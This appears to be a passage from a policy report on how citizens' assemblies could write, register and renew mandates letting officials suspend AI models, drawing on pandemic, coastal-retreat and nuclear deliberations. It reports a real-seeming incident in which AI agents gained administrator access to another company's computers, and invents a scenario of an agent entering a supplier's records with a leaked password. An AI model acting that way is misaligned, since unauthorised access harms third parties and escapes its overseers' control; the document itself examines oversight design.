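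A short incident also leaves less time to consult the public while it is happening. *Public engagement in decision‐making regarding the management of the COVID‐19 epidemic* reports that almost all of the 35 Dutch citizens questioned in 2020 wanted governments to consult the public on an epidemic, possibly after the first acute phase, with experts keeping the final say. The large Dutch consultation run by Mouter and colleagues fitted that pattern, because the lockdown lasted long enough for people to advise on easing it. An AI incident may be over once its acute phase ends, leaving no later period for consultation.

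Private control also makes AI a harder case. Participants in the 2005 project assumed that the government would buy and distribute all the vaccine, so officials could carry out whatever priorities they chose. But an official who suspends an AI model depends on its owner to switch it off, or at least not to obstruct the order. People in Seattle were content to let doctors judge who was likely to survive, but the engineers who best understand a dangerous model usually work for the company that would lose money if it were suspended, and few people in the Swiss survey trusted such companies.

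During a pandemic, the public can follow many of the measurements that officials use, such as hospital admissions and deaths. But much of the evidence about an AI system is in company logs, and some of it may be too dangerous to publish. If officials do nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the trigger condition was never met or officials ignored the mandate. That would make it much harder to learn from one AI emergency how to write a better mandate for the next.

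People in the pandemic forums could also take the danger for granted and argue about what to do. Even so, lay participants in Maryland looked for a way out of the dilemma by asking whether someone could build more ventilators or whether patients could share them. Members of an AI assembly may similarly ask why engineers can't simply fix the model, and some will doubt that it is dangerous. Organisers will need to spend more of the time on the facts and explain when a quick repair would not work.

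The reluctance to withdraw care may carry over to AI more directly. People may find it much harder to accept suspending a model that clinics already use than blocking the release of a new one, even though both could deprive patients of the same help. Organisers should ask about both, because if they ask only about new releases, an official could mistake the answers for permission to suspend a working system.

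## Writing, registering and renewing a public mandate

Somebody has to turn an assembly's answer into a short text that officials can apply within hours and that anyone else can check afterwards. The assembly may distinguish between blocking a new model and suspending one that clinics already use, but a minister won't find that distinction during an emergency if it is in the middle of a long report.

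### Why the text needs a date

Registration in advance comes from clinical trials. A drug trial may measure ten outcomes, from survival to blood pressure. If the drug does nothing, and each outcome independently has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A researcher who chooses the outcome afterwards can therefore often report that a useless drug works. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before the first patient enrols, so that readers can compare the published outcome with the registered one.

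Officials have a similar freedom in an emergency. Suppose there are ten plausible grounds for suspending a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of being arguably met in a given year. A minister who can pick the ground afterwards will find one in about 65% of years, even if the model is harmless. A dated public text removes most of that freedom. It also helps officials who act early, because a company can't later claim that the public would have accepted a shutdown only after somebody died.

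Researchers still switch outcomes after registering a study, and registration helps others catch this only if somebody compares the results with the registered plan. A mandate likewise needs a reviewer whose job is to compare each order with the registered text. Organisers should date every amendment and keep the old versions public. Officials should not be able to rely on an amendment made after an incident began.

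Some details, such as how an attack works, may be too dangerous to publish. Organisers can put them in a confidential annex and publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If they release the annex years later, readers can confirm that nobody has rewritten it.

### Triggers on a New Zealand coast

Residents of Hawke's Bay in New Zealand have helped write conditions for drastic steps, including abandoning their homes. Their councils began planning in 2014 for erosion and flooding between Clifton and Tangoio. Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy* describes how two community panels, advised by experts, compared six options for each of nine stretches of coast. At Haumoana, they recommended rebuilding the beach and holding it in place with barriers for the first 50 years, then "managed retreat", which means moving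 people and buildings away from the sea.

Nobody knows what year the sea will make retreat necessary, so the plan ties its steps to events. Traverse Environmental's *Adaptation Thresholds Development Report* (2022) describes a threshold as a situation that residents do not want to see happen. A trigger is an earlier point at which councils must decide what to do, while they still have time to prevent that situation. Signals are warnings that a trigger or threshold may be near.

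Residents started with the thresholds. In the first of three workshops, they listed how erosion and flooding would affect them. Council engineers and emergency staff later did the same exercise without seeing the residents' answers. The organisers kept only conditions that coastal hazards would cause and that someone could collect data on. Residents then corrected the draft figures.

One of the resulting thresholds is met when flooding cuts off an essential service to most of a community for at least 48 hours, more than once every five years. Another is met when half the properties cannot get insurance against coastal hazards. The report proposes who should monitor each threshold. By contrast, a draft strategy for another stretch of New Zealand's coast would close part of a road "when it becomes unsafe", according to the Otago Daily Times article *Beach Rd to be permanently closed once draft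 coastal strategy is adopted*. Engineers could reasonably disagree for months about whether the road had become unsafe.

The same method would suit AI. Citizens can say what they want to prevent, and specialists can work out how early officials would have to act. If it takes time d to notice an event, c to certify it and x to carry out the measure, the trigger must come before the threshold by at least

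d + c + x.

On the coast, adding gravel to a beach takes months, building a sea wall takes years and retreat takes more than ten years. In the Hugging Face incident, agents gained administrator-level access to another company's computers about four days after reaching the internet. Unauthorised internet access would therefore have been an early enough trigger only if people could notice it, certify it and stop the agents within that time. OpenAI took 11 days to notice. Even a well-worded trigger won't help if nobody is watching for it, so a mandate also has to specify who must monitor what.

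Hawke's Bay also shows that work can run into trouble after the deliberation. The panels held eleven workshops, and the councils adopted their recommendations to begin the next phase. Ministry for the Environment and Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Challenges with implementing the Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120* (2020) explains why the work was then at risk of stalling. The councils could not agree which of them was responsible, and planning law made it hard to respond to new information. There was also no agreed way to share costs of NZ$130–285 million over a century.

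Cyclone Gabrielle struck in 2023, while the strategy was still a proposal. In March 2026 the regional council was asking residents who should pay, to inform a spending plan for 2027 (Hawke's Bay Regional Council's *Community asked how coastal hazard risks should be funded* (2026)). The thresholds also lacked the views of tangata whenua, the Māori people of the area, whose involvement Traverse Environmental considers necessary for the thresholds to be legitimate. An AI assembly should therefore settle who pays for backup services, and hear from the people a measure would affect most, before anyone registers the mandate's text.

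### A mandate for suspending a model

The mandate below is an invented example in which an assembly of 100 people approved the text by 78 votes to 22, under a rule that required a two-thirds majority.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Measure | The minister may order a company to stop offering one named model in this country. The company must keep a copy so that it can restore the service. |
| Trigger condition | The model has entered another organisation's computers without the owner's permission, and has done so again after the company had a chance to stop it. |
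| Evidence standard | Records from two independent sources, at least one outside the company, show each entry. |
| Certifier | Three university engineers on call, with no financial ties to any AI company. Two must agree. They must publish their finding within 12 hours of receiving the evidence. |
| Maximum duration | 72 hours. A judge may extend the order once, by up to seven days, after hearing the company. |
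| Safeguards | Hospitals and clinics keep the service. The company may appeal at once. The minister must publish the order and the reasons for it. |
| Conditions for ending | The order ends as soon as the certifier finds that the company has stopped the entries. |
| Recorded dissent | Of the 22 members who voted against, 14 would allow suspension only after somebody had been hurt. Eight objected that exempt clinics could keep a dangerous model running. |
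| Expiry date | Twelve months after registration. The limits on officials remain until a new mandate replaces them. |

Suppose that one Tuesday evening, a medical supplier finds an AI agent reading its customer records. The agent has logged in with a password that an employee posted online by mistake. It is working for a chain of clinics, which asked it to find out what competitors pay for bandages. The AI company confirms the login from its own records and blocks the agent. On Wednesday morning, a second supplier reports an intrusion by the same model. Its logs are incomplete, and the AI company says it can find no trace of the intrusion.

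The agent entered the first supplier's computers without permission. The password was public, but the supplier had not invited anyone to use it. If the clause had required the agent to "break through security", lawyers could have argued about whether using a public password counted. The trigger specifies an act, not a goal, so it doesn't matter that the clinics never asked for a break-in. Both the supplier and the AI company have records of the log-in, so the evidence is good enough.

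But the trigger also requires a second entry, and the only evidence of one is an incomplete set of logs. The certifier therefore has to refuse, so the minister cannot use the mandate on Wednesday. Patients and businesses have kept a useful service if the second report is a mistake, but if it is accurate, the model may enter more computers while investigators look for proof.

The refusal exposes two weaknesses in the draft. The AI company controls the records that could settle the question, and it benefits if they show nothing. The drafters could add that one outside source is enough if the company fails to hand over complete records within six hours. They could also let the minister take a milder step based on one source, blocking the model from logging in to outside systems for 24 hours while still letting clinics use it to write notes.

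The exemption for clinics is a third weakness. An agent working for clinics made the first entry, and the exemption would have kept it running during a suspension. The eight dissenters had foreseen this. Because the mandate records their reason as well as the vote, the drafters can see how to fix the clause, for example by letting clinics keep only a version that cannot reach computers outside their own network.

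### Giving the mandate force

At a minimum, a government can promise to publish which clauses it accepts and why it rejects the others. The promise is easy to make, but critics can quote it. Britain's climate assembly was also advisory. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it existed to inform a political chamber.

President Moon Jae-in of South Korea went further in 2017 and promised to follow the public's advice, Aju Daily reported. He had campaigned on phasing out nuclear power, but faced an outcry when he halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, that had already cost $1.4 billion. The government then held a deliberative poll, the first time South Korea had used such a method for national policy, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *South Korea's 'unstable' nuclear energy policy* (2023). The company building the reactors expected a three-month pause to cost about $88 million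 (World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people and drew 500 from the 5,981 who were interested in taking part. They matched the group on sex, age and attitudes to the reactors. The Swiss organisers of the AI assembly did not match their group on attitudes to AI. Over 33 days, participants received online lectures and a 70-page sourcebook. The case for building came before the case against in half the copies, and after it in the rest. The process ended with a three-day forum.

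Of the 471 people who stayed to the end, 59.5% voted to resume construction and 40.5% to stop it. Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the gap was far larger than the poll's 3.5-point margin of error, and that many people in their twenties and thirties had changed their minds. Moon accepted the result and asked supporters of his pledge to do the same (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

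This is good evidence that a leader can keep such a promise when the answer is unwelcome, though the result also spared him from abandoning reactors that were more than a quarter built. The promise may have improved the deliberation too. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares two Korean deliberations on nuclear energy and argues that participation works better when people have reason to think the government might accept the outcome.

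But a leader's promise does not bind their successors. The Korean participants also favoured reducing nuclear power in the long run, by 53.2% to 35.5%, and Moon kept his ban on further reactors. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, reversed the phase-out after taking office in 2022. The government may change several times before an emergency mandate is needed.

A promise can also be ambiguous. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate without a "filter". According to the consultancy Carbone 4, this meant putting them to parliament or a referendum, or enacting them directly by regulation, except for three he could reject. The convention took nine months, cost €6.7 million and produced 149 proposals, of which Macron committed himself to 146 (IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*).

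Carbone 4 later counted 18 proposals adopted as they stood, or 12% of the total, with 26 left out and the rest adopted in part. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) found that 20% had been implemented and another 51% implemented in modified form. The later study had more time to observe results, and researchers can also disagree about how much a proposal may change before it becomes a different one. The study also found the government more responsive to detailed proposals, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a precise mandate. But the government preferred incentives to regulation, and emergency measures are very different from incentives.

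Partial adoption is more dangerous for an emergency mandate than for a climate plan. If a government takes the power to suspend models but drops the 72-hour limit, it keeps most of the text but adopts a measure that nobody in the assembly voted for. The mandate should therefore state that officials may claim its authority only if they accept every part. Giraudet et al. (2022), who observed the French convention, call for stronger commitments on how governments follow up an assembly's proposals.

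Lawmakers can bind future governments by writing a mandate's triggers into a statute, for example through one of the shutdown bills now before legislatures. But the triggers would soon be out of date, and changing them would take another act. As a compromise, the statute could set the procedure and the limits, while regulations take the triggers from the latest registered mandate and expire with it.

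Ireland has used referendums to let the wider public decide on recommendations from smaller groups. The Citizens' Assembly established in 2016 considered abortion as well as climate change, according to The Irish Times' *Macron to receive citizens convention members following climate report*. It recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and about 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban in May 2018. In 2015, 62% of voters had approved same-sex marriage after a convention of citizens and politicians recommended it.

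In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with about 68% and 74% voting no, even though an assembly had recommended changes in both areas. The government had altered the assembly's wording, so the results don't show how people would have voted on the original. An assembly on AI should insist that any referendum use the assembly's own wording.

A referendum partly answers Lafont's objection, because people outside the assembly can reject its judgement. But it is slow. The abortion vote came about 19 months after the assembly first met, and the invented mandate would have expired by then. Voters could instead approve only the lasting limits and the procedure for choosing triggers, and a mini-public could revise the triggers each year.

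A company could adopt a mandate within days and apply it to its own training runs without waiting for a law, but it could abandon the mandate just as quickly. The commitment would be more credible if the company wrote it into contracts with customers, who could then sue if the company broke it, or gave the certifier direct authority to stop a test.

### Expiry and rehearsal

A mandate should expire before the systems it describes become unrecognisable. If some relevant ability doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) in T months. An assembly that will tolerate growth by a factor of k before looking again should therefore set the expiry at

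T = D × log₂(k).

If an AI system's ability doubles every six months and the tolerance is fourfold growth, the mandate lasts 12 months. The New Zealand draft strategy with the vague road closure provides for a review every three years. That interval may suit a slowly eroding cliff, but an AI system's ability would grow 64-fold in that time at the assumed pace. The assembly should also meet early if someone uses the mandate or a new kind of system appears.

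The powers should expire unless they are renewed, but the limits on them should stay in force. If the 72-hour cap also lapsed, a minister who disliked it could end it by delaying the next assembly. If only the powers lapse, officials who want to keep them have a reason to organise the renewal.

Rehearsals can show whether different people apply the wording the same way. Organisers might ask two teams of certifiers to read the same 20 invented case files separately. If each team finds the trigger met in half the files, they would agree on about ten by chance. Agreement on 14 would be only four-tenths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so the drafters should rewrite the clause. Officials and companies should also rehearse, at an unannounced hour, while an observer times how long they take to notice that the trigger has been met, certify it and carry out the suspension. If they take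 longer than the trigger allows, it has to be set to trip earlier.

Organisers should also survey the original participants every six months with the same questions. If support for a clause falls below the required majority in two surveys, the assembly should reopen that clause even if the mandate has not expired. Organisers should put the same questions to a fresh sample as well, because original participants who have lost interest may stop replying, which could make the group's views look more stable than they are.

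### Meeting again within days

No set of triggers will cover every case, so organisers could keep a reserve panel of people who have already been briefed and have agreed to meet online at short notice. The reserve has to be larger than the number needed, because some members won't be free. If 30 people are needed and each has an even chance of being free, a reserve of 60 will be enough only about 55% of the time, while a reserve of 80 will be enough about 99% of the time. Both figures assume that the emergency hasn't cut off internet access.

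Four organisations tested a fast online deliberation in Britain in May and June 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. They asked 28 people when technologies such as a contact-tracing app, which tells users they have been near an infected person, would be appropriate. Traverse and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2020) report in *Leaving Lockdown Public Debate* that participants spent about ten hours over three weeks, and that the project took ten weeks from idea to findings.

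Speed affected who took part. The organisers recruited through community groups in one urban and one rural area where they already had contacts. They chose 31 of the 54 people who expressed interest, all 31 of whom were already online. The group had somewhat too many women and too few of the youngest and oldest adults. A reserve panel could avoid much of this, because organisers would have drawn and equipped its members beforehand.

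The shortage of facts would be harder to avoid. Of the 19 participants who gave feedback, 18 found the information clear. Yet among the 24 who answered each survey, the number who felt poorly informed about the app rose from nine to 13. The organisers think people had learned enough to see which questions nobody could answer. For example, the government had not published the results of its trial of the app on the Isle of Wight. A panel meeting two days into an AI incident would probably know even less.

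News also kept changing the discussion. During the three weeks, the public learned that the prime minister's chief adviser had broken lockdown rules, and participants wondered why anyone would trust an app from a government they distrusted. This distrust was relevant to whether participants would use the app, but it could easily affect their views on everything else.

Ada Lovelace Institute's *Confidence in a crisis?* (2020) sets out four conditions for trust that participants settled on: published evidence, independent review, clear rules on data and protection for vulnerable people. The organisers did not ask them for firm recommendations, partly because too little evidence was public for them to weigh the trade-offs. The institute also proposed a standing group of advisers on technology in emergencies. Such a group could do much of a certifier's work.

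A reserve panel meeting over a weekend should have a much narrower task than an assembly. Ten hours of discussion would in theory fit into a weekend, but the organisers concluded that even their one-hour group discussions were too short and recommended 90 minutes. Korean participants had made the same complaint about hour-long sessions for nine or ten people. The panel could decide whether to extend a suspension or whether a new danger is similar enough to a listed one, but it should not write a mandate from scratch.

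### How a mandate can go wrong

Assemblies may write vague triggers because members who disagree can all vote for them. If half the members would act after any injury and half only after a death, both halves can accept "serious harm", but the certifier then has to resolve the disagreement during the emergency. It would be better to register both versions with the votes for each, and use the rule on majorities to decide which one counts.

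Developers can also design around a trigger. A company might rename a suspended model and offer it again, or have a subsidiary "consent" afterward to intrusions by the company's agents. The drafters can specify that an order covers every version built from the same weights, and that consent must come before the intrusion. A rival could also exploit the trigger by using a competitor's model to stage two break-ins and get it suspended. The certifier should therefore ask whether blocking a few accounts would be enough.

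An official may also use a real trigger as a pretext. Imagine that 12 companies meet the trigger condition over several years, and that six of them have criticised the minister. The minister suspends five of the six critics' models but only one of the other six. Each order looks lawful by itself, but if the minister had chosen six companies at random, at least five would have been critics only about 4% of the time. Reviewers can notice this pattern only if the certifier publishes every case in which the trigger was met, including those where the minister did nothing.

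Public deliberation can serve political ends. *Democratic innovations as a party tool* (Huang, Chen and Park, 2021) analyses public participation on nuclear energy in Taiwan and South Korea as a tool of party politics. Critics of South Korea's Shin-Kori poll said that halting construction beforehand pressured participants to vote against the reactors. A government that suspends an AI model and then asks an assembly whether it was right creates the same pressure, so governments should consult the assembly before they issue any order.

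Officials may also fail to act when a danger is not on the list, because acting within a mandate is safer for their careers than acting without one. The text should state that officials keep their other legal powers and that nothing is forbidden merely because the assembly did not mention it. At least one rehearsal a year should use a danger the mandate does not mention, so that officials practise finding the law they would rely on, calling the reserve panel and explaining publicly why they did not wait.
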